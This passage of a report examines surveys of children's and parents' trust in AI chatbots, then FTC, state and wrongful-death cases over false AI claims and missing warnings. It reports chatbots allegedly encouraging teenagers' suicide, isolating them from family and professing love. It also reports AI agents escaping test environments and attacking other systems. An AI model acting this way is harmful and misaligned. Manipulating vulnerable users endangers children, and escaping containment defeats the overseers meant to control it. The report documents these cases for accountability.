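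Parents may not be well placed to correct children who trust AI too much. YouGov (2026) found that 17% of American parents with children under 18 have a great deal of trust in AI's ability to make unbiased decisions, compared with 6% of other adults. These parents tend to be younger than other adults, which might explain some of the difference.

### Friends and feelings

In an earlier Internet Matters survey of 1,000 British children and 2,000 parents, 35% of the children who used chatbots said it was like talking to a friend. Six in ten parents said they worried that their children believe chatbots are real people.

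The children's answers don't by themselves justify that worry, because a child can enjoy a friendly conversation with something they know is a machine. In Common Sense Media's survey, 11% of the children who use AI agreed that it sometimes seems to understand them better than most people do. The figure was 25% among those who had discussed feelings or personal problems with it and 22% among those who found it hard to make friends. One child wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend." These answers fit Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's view that people can become attached to a chatbot they know is a machine.

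None of these questions shows whether children think a chatbot has feelings. Researchers could ask a nine-year-old whether ChatGPT is sad when she stops talking to it, then ask her to explain her answer. An interview would suit this better than a tick-box survey, because "yes" could mean that she believes it or is playing along. Children's answers would help companies judge how much it matters when a chatbot implies it has feelings, as ChatGPT did in tests.

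### Who tells children about the limits

Children are more likely to hear about AI from an adult than to read a help page. Just over half of the parents in Pew's survey said they ever talk to their teen about chatbots. In Common Sense Media's survey, 56% of children said a parent had talked to them about using AI safely, but 34% of those who use AI daily had never had such a talk.

eSafety found that 93% of parents in Australia discuss online safety with their children, but only 11% have discussed how people can use or misuse generative AI. The American figures are probably higher partly because parents can answer yes to a question about "safety" or "chatbots" after a very short talk.

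Schools explain the rules for using AI in schoolwork more often than how to check its answers. 73% of children told Common Sense Media that their school or a teacher had explained what they should and shouldn't use AI for in schoolwork, but only 51% said anyone there had explained how to tell whether its answers are accurate. Among 9- to 12-year-olds, the second figure was 42%.

McClain and colleagues found that 43% of parents in households earning less than $30,000 had talked to their teen about chatbots, compared with 56% in higher-income households. A company that relies on parents to pass on its warnings will therefore reach a smaller share of children in poorer families, where parents are also more likely to accept a chatbot as a source of emotional support.

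### What parents ask for

The National Parents Union, an American advocacy group, asked parents of public-school pupils twice in 2026 what the law should require of chatbots. Its *February 2026 Survey Topline* covers 1,511 parents, and its *May 2026 Survey Topline* covers 1,527.

| Should the law require chatbots to do this? | Yes in February | Yes in May |
|---|---|---|
| Alert parents if a child discusses or asks about potentially harmful or illegal behavior | 85% | 90% |
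| Show minors a pop-up warning before sensitive content | 86% | 89% |
| Let parents limit the topics | 84% | 84% |
| Let parents see the child's conversations | Not asked | 83% |
| Require a parent's permission | 79% | 81% |

Support for alerts rose by five points between February and May, but the pollsters had also changed the survey's layout. Parents saw the measures together in a grid in February and each on its own page in May. The pollsters recruited the February sample from an online pool of volunteers, whose views may differ from those of other parents even after weighting.

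Majorities this large still make it very likely that most American parents support these measures in principle. It is harder to tell how much they would give up for them, because the questions didn't mention false alarms, the child's privacy or the chance that a teenager would stop asking for help. "Potentially harmful or illegal behavior" is also broad enough that it could cover a 16-year-old asking how strong a beer is, and some of the 90% might not want an alert about that.

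*How* parents would like to get information is even less clear. Microsoft's *2025 Global Online Safety Survey* (2025) asked people to rate eight ways to help children with AI, including parental controls, on-screen reminders that the user is talking to an AI, educational materials, and sources for AI-generated content. Between 73% and 80% called each one helpful, but because people could approve of all eight, the small differences are weak evidence of which they would choose.

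Microsoft's list and the National Parents Union's both left out the kinds of disclosure that might help most: an error rate, an example of a typical failure and an independent safety rating. So their results can't show whether parents would most like a short label, a direct alert or a rating.

Researchers could estimate how much parents value each safety feature by asking them to choose between invented homework apps. They could show each parent two apps, one with a safety rating and no alerts, and the other with alerts and no rating, ask which they would install, and then repeat this with other combinations. They could also tell parents that most alerts would be false alarms and see how many changed their minds.

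Parents want more information about AI at school. In May, 88% said schools should tell parents if their child will be using AI in class. In February, 39% said they wanted to take part in their school's decisions about AI tools but needed more information, and 67% said more needed to be done to tell parents how educational technology platforms may use children's data.

### Where teenagers and parents disagree

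Parents and children disagree more about how to use AI than about whether to regulate it. Three in four of each group told Common Sense Media that they support government oversight. But most of the children thought using AI in school assignments was innovative and should be encouraged, while most parents thought it was unacceptable and should have consequences. A company that describes its chatbot as a homework helper could therefore attract teenagers and alarm their parents.

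The National Parents Union asked only parents about alerts and access to conversations, so its survey didn't measure whether teenagers would accept either. What children say about asking for help provides some indirect evidence. Nine in ten children told the Family Online Safety Institute that they could talk to their parents if something online made them feel unsafe. In Common Sense Media's survey, 17% of chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. But only 33% of those children had told a trusted adult about the most recent time, and 53% had not.

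The two results could both be true. A child might not bother to report a crude joke but would still tell a parent about something frightening, and the second result comes from only about 140 children. Still, the second result suggests that parents can't rely on their child to tell them about a bad answer, which is an argument for alerts. The same reluctance could lead teenagers to avoid a chatbot that reports to their parents.

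A useful survey would ask teenagers about specific monitoring designs. They might object to a parent reading every conversation but accept an alert that names only the type of concern, as OpenAI's does. They might also prefer to choose who gets the alert, as adults can with ChatGPT, and name an aunt or a school counselor.

### Wanting information and using it

Surveys of chatbot users go out of date quickly. In Britain, 64% of children aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot when Internet Matters published its first figures, and 71% had by May 2026, according to Lai (2026). Pew, Common Sense Media and the Family Online Safety Institute all finished their surveys months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, so their results can't show whether parents know about or understand its protections.

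People may also want protections that they wouldn't use. In the National Parents Union's surveys, 84% of parents wanted the law to require chatbots to let them limit topics, but only about half of families with smartphone access in the Family Online Safety Institute's survey had parental controls on the phone. These were different groups of parents, asked about different controls, so the gap is only suggestive. Some parents may also want controls to exist for others but have decided that their own child doesn't need them.

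Companies could measure the gap directly by counting how many parents open a page about parental controls, how many then link an account, and how many keep it linked six months later. The FTC has already ordered seven companies to provide part of this information.

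## Legal cases: false claims and missing warnings

Researchers can test a product from the outside, but a regulator or court can order a company to hand over its own test records and can then compare them with what the company told customers. In several cases about false claims for AI products, this comparison has produced precise figures. Cases about missing warnings involve much worse harm, including the deaths of teenagers, but so far they have produced more allegations than established facts.

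The documents in a case differ a lot in how much they prove. A complaint contains one side's accusations. A company that settles usually admits nothing. A judge who refuses to dismiss a suit assumes that the accusations are true and decides only that, if they are, the company could have broken the law. A court establishes what happened only after it has heard evidence, and few AI cases have reached that stage.

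### When a claim counts as deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy statement the FTC issued in 1983, a statement or an omission is deceptive if:

1. it is likely to mislead customers;
2. those customers are interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances;
3. it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone was deceived. If an advertisement targets a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

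A second rule is that sellers must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends partly on what a test would cost and how much harm a false claim could do. A seller who promises a certain level of proof in an advertisement must have at least that much.

A claim can break the law even if it turns out to be true. Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot gets 95% of tax questions right, but has never tested it. Even if a later test finds that the chatbot gets 96% right, the company had no basis for the claim when it made it.

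The evidence rule partly fixes a problem Grossman saw with claims that buyers can't verify, because it makes the seller check them. But it applies only to claims a company makes, so it also gives companies a reason to stay vague. A company that advertises "help with your taxes" without an accuracy figure needs much less evidence than one that promises 95% accuracy.

### A robot lawyer and a 98% detector

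DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service for problems such as parking tickets and small claims. The company called the service a "robot lawyer" and an "AI lawyer" that could draft "ironclad" demand letters, according to the FTC's analysis of the case. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired attorneys to check its legal features.

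The lack of testing was enough for the FTC to bring a case without showing that the letters were bad, but it also meant that customers had no error rate.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 14, 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has good evidence. The same rule applies to any other professional services it offers, including accounting, teaching and medicine. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the accusations.

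The order also required DoNotPay to email everyone it could identify who had first subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The email says that, according to the FTC, the company lacked proof for some of its advertising. It doesn't suggest that customers ask a lawyer to review documents the service has already written for them. DoNotPay had 180 days to send most of these emails, so someone who joined in January 2021 might not have received one until July 2025.

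Workado sold a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Workado claimed the program was more than 98% accurate on text from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). In testing, the underlying model correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text.

The FTC's explanation for the gap shows how a fact about a model can become a false claim about a product. Workado had not created or trained the model it used, according to the complaint quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*. The model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, while Workado's customers typically submitted marketing copy and other plain writing. Workado had not tested whether the model would be as accurate on their texts. Even a carefully measured high score on scholarly abstracts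 would have given those customers little evidence that the model worked on their own writing.

Workado also settled without admitting or denying the charges. It had to email its subscribers and stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support, but it did not have to pay anything. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) includes the text of the email, which repeats the 98% figure and explains that the FTC found no proof for it. The email doesn't mention the 53%, so an editor who had used the detector to turn away freelancers would not learn from it that the program had missed nearly half of the AI-written text in a test. It ends with the company's hope that customers will keep using the tool as a guide to improve their writing.

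The FTC's published analysis describes one more duty, which would have required Workado to post a statement on its website describing the evidence for an accuracy claim within a day of making it. This duty would have helped future customers most, but the proposed order refers to such a provision without containing it. The duty is also missing from the list that the FTC gave when it approved the final version.

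### What the FTC accepts as proof

Both orders require "competent and reliable evidence", which means tests or other research that qualified people carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Lawyers have well-established ways to judge trials of new drugs, but the standards for claims about AI performance are still developing, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025).

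The most detailed guide may be the list of records that Workado has to keep if it makes another accuracy claim. They must show:

- how it ran the test, and why it chose those methods and measures;
- where the test data came from, and why they suit the ways customers are expected to use the product;
- what it did to keep the test data separate from the data used to train the model;
- the full statistical analysis, including early results and tables of which kinds of text the program confused.

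Each of these guards against a particular kind of misleadingly high score. For example, if a model saw the test questions in training, a high score may only show that it remembers them. A detector that labels every text as AI-written would correctly identify 100% of AI-written text, and the problem would appear only in a table that also includes results for human-written text.

Records like these would also help readers judge the 4.2% hallucination rate that OpenAI advertised for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI is under no such order. Workado has to keep its records in case the FTC asks for them, but it doesn't have to publish them. Customers could learn a lot from these records and from the operators' risk assessments under Adam's Law, but they will probably never see either.

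### Claims made to hospitals, investors and advertisers

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the software's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

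A rate that low is very hard to prove. If reviewers check a random sample of summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three divided by the number they checked. To support a claim of less than one in 100,000, they would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If they checked 3,000 and found none, they could rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, a hundred times the claimed rate. A company can also lower the rate by counting fewer mistakes as severe.

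Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a measure, it must explain what the measure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor back up its claims. It must also tell customers about known limitations and about uses that could harm patients. These are among the most useful disclosure duties in any of these cases. They resemble Article 13 of the EU AI Act and have the same gap, because the information goes to the hospital and not to the patient.

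The shopping app Nate promised to complete a purchase from any online store with one tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors, from whom he had raised more than $40 million. According to the indictment, Saniger told them that AI completed the purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines completed them by hand. These are allegations about what investors were told, but if they are true, workers were handling details that shoppers thought they were giving to a program. Chatbot users who ask about human review likewise want to know whether a person sees what they enter.

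| Seller | What it claimed | What the authority alleged | Outcome | What customers must learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its service works like a human lawyer | No tests against a lawyer's work | Settlement, $193,000 | That the FTC found too little proof |
| Workado | 98% accuracy in detecting AI text | About 53% on non-academic text | Settlement, no payment | That the FTC found no proof |
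| Pieces | Less than one severe error per 100,000 | The figures were likely inaccurate | Settlement, no payment | What its figures mean, and known limitations |
| Nate | AI completes purchases | People did nearly all the work | Criminal charges against the founder | Nothing |

Other cases concern promises to business customers. In August 2025, the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software for automated sales and customer-service calls. The FTC alleged that the company made false claims about how much buyers could earn and failed to honor its refund guarantees, and that some buyers lost as much as $250,000.

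In 2026, Cox Media Group was the subject of an FTC case. It had told advertisers that its "Active Listening" service could target people based on conversations picked up by their phones and other devices. Advertisers can see whether sales go up, but they can't easily tell whether the service listens to anyone. A claim like this can also harm people who never buy the service, by making them believe that their phones are spying on them.

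### Which sellers end up in court

DoNotPay was one of five cases in Operation AI Comply, which the FTC announced in September 2024. Three others involved schemes that promised people an income from online shops supposedly powered by AI. The fifth was against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC set aside its settlement order against Rytr in December 2025.

*"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the FTC brought more than a dozen further cases about exaggerated or invented AI abilities in 2025. Many of the most recent concern claims made to other businesses. In several, the FTC also charged vendors who supplied the misleading sales material.

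We can't tell from these cases how common false claims are. The FTC chooses which companies to pursue, and for a long time it mostly chose small ones. That may be because small sellers make wilder claims, or because they are easier to beat. A large company can afford a long lawsuit, and its lawyers have usually added a footnote qualifying the claim. In Astra's launch post, for example, OpenAI's note about maximum scores makes the scores harder to attack as false, even though most readers will miss it.

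Settlements also leave the facts partly unresolved. A small company might pay $193,000 because the accusations are true, or because a trial would cost more. The DoNotPay and Workado cases are better evidence of how sellers come to make unsupported claims than of how often they do.

The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own review body, looks at problems that may never reach a court, though its decisions don't have the force of law. Fleischaker reports that it has criticized companies for advertising AI features before releasing them, for demonstrations showing better results than the product can consistently deliver, and for productivity claims based on users' impressions. A misleading demonstration probably influences more people than a false percentage and is much harder to test.

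### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Product liability law can also require a maker to warn people about a danger, even if it has made no false claim. In general, the maker must warn about risks that it knew or should have known about and that ordinary users wouldn't recognize. Someone who sues usually has to show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. A court may therefore have to decide whether a particular parent would have noticed the warning, believed it and acted on it, which are the same steps that psychologists examine when they study safety labels.

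Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with the app's characters. She alleged that the company had designed the app to draw children in and had failed to warn them or their parents of the dangers. She also pointed out that the app was rated 12+ in Apple's store until the summer of 2024, and that some characters presented themselves as therapists.

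Character.AI's chats included a notice reminding users that everything the characters said was made up. This was more informative than a notice saying only that the user was talking to an AI, but it didn't cover dependence or self-harm, the dangers at issue in the lawsuit. The characters could also contradict the notice. For example, a boy might read that a character is invented, then receive a far more engaging message from the same company's product when the character says it loves him.

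The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words as speech, and that the app was a service rather than a product, which would have put it outside product liability law. In May 2025, the judge rejected the free-speech argument and let most of the claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In this narrow ruling, the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage, and allowed product claims about the app's design but not about the ideas the characters expressed.

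In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families but did not publish the terms. Because they settled, no jury will decide whether the company's notice was good enough, and other companies can't learn from the case what an adequate warning to a 14-year-old would look like.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, over the death of their son Adam, who was 16. They allege that ChatGPT became his suicide coach and systematically isolated him from his family. Their claims include defective design and failure to warn. They say OpenAI knew that ChatGPT could foster dependence and that its safeguards could fail, but told neither Adam nor his parents.

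On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A parent who knew this could have treated three hours with ChatGPT as more worrying than a quick question about homework. The legal question is what OpenAI knew before Adam's death that April, and company documents could be much better evidence of that than a blog post from August.

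OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited anyone from bypassing the safeguards. It cited the clause in which users accept that they rely on the output at their sole risk. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been at risk long before he started using it.

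The argument about the terms is the weakest answer to the claim about warnings, because "sole risk" assigns responsibility for a harm without describing what the harm might be. A parent who had read all the terms would still not have known that the safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on.

The 100 referrals are more relevant, because they were specific and reached the person in danger. But they didn't reach his parents, and a referral to a helpline doesn't warn anyone about ChatGPT itself. If the same conversations contained the encouragement the family alleges, a jury would have to decide how much weight to give the referrals.

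The Raines may also have to show what they would have done with a warning. OpenAI had no parental controls for ChatGPT until the end of September 2025, so Adam's parents couldn't have linked an account or received an alert. They could have talked to him, watched him more closely or forbidden the app. Many parents would say they would have done at least one of these, but the law requires a judgment about what the Raines themselves would have done.

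In early 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raines' case with 12 others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December 1, the number had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets one judge deal with evidence and legal questions that the cases share, but it has no bearing on who is right.

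One of the newer lawsuits suggests that a good warning would be hard to write. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told a reporter that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that, by Habib's count, the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A parent told to watch for talk of self-harm might have been reassured by these conversations because they looked like a discussion of Aristotle.

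Federal Judge Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to pause a separate case, about harm to another person, until the state cases were over. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that one reason was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. He did not rule on whether OpenAI's warnings were adequate. But if courts ask about specific risks, a general notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" will not be much of a defense.

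"Duty to warn" can also mean a duty to alert someone about a dangerous user. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A claim like this concerns what OpenAI's detectors and reviewers do and when the company calls the police, so a better notice in the app would make no difference to it.

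### Nine states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have combined the two kinds of accusation. They say that OpenAI promised parents a safe product and left out the dangers.

Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026, naming both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites a LinkedIn post in which OpenAI told families about keeping teenagers safe by default. It also describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, diagnoses crop problems and handles staff matters for a family tamale business. The state alleges that none of these advertisements disclosed that ChatGPT can be wrong.

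Florida's courts give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5, so the federal test for deception matters here too. OpenAI could answer that everyone who opens ChatGPT sees a notice that it can make mistakes, but people see that notice only after the advertisement has influenced them.

Florida cites an international study as evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable. The study found that AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time. That is a serious problem for people who get their news from chatbots, but the figure combines several companies' products and is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles seed plantings or payroll. Tests of the tasks in the advertisements would strengthen Florida's case, and OpenAI should have had that evidence before it ran the ads.

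The claim about safety is harder to test because parents might take "safe" to mean that ChatGPT never gives a teenager a harmful answer, that it rarely does, or only that it has some protections. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a page from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. A ruling on what parents reasonably understand by the word could affect how chatbot companies advertise to families.

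On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits against OpenAI. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also accuse it of calling ChatGPT trustworthy even though it gives bad medical and tax advice, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

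The eight lawsuits filed on one day provide little more evidence than one would, because the states share the same lawyers and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. They do pose a greater legal threat than a single lawsuit, since judges in nine states could now reach different conclusions.

One of the states' weaker accusations is that ChatGPT's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ were part of a façade of safety. The 12+ rating probably just reflected the categories Apple offered at the time, so it is poor evidence of an intention to mislead.

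OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all of the incidents in the complaints may date from before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The states answer that the new version isn't clearly safer. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests give them some support, but can't show that a promise about an earlier version was false. To show that, the states need to find out what OpenAI knew when it made each claim.

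### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC has more investigative power than most plaintiffs. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then reported that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other computer systems.

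Two weeks later, on October 14, the FTC sent each of the two companies a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the agency requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC plans to make senior executives testify about their products. These details come from a single unnamed source.

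The request for marketing materials matters most for users. Unlike the FTC's 2025 study of chatbots, this investigation can lead directly to a lawsuit. If Anthropic or OpenAI described a product as safe while its own records showed otherwise, the FTC could compare the two, as it did with Workado's 98% claim. It could also find that the companies had good evidence for their claims, or that the claims were too vague to be false.
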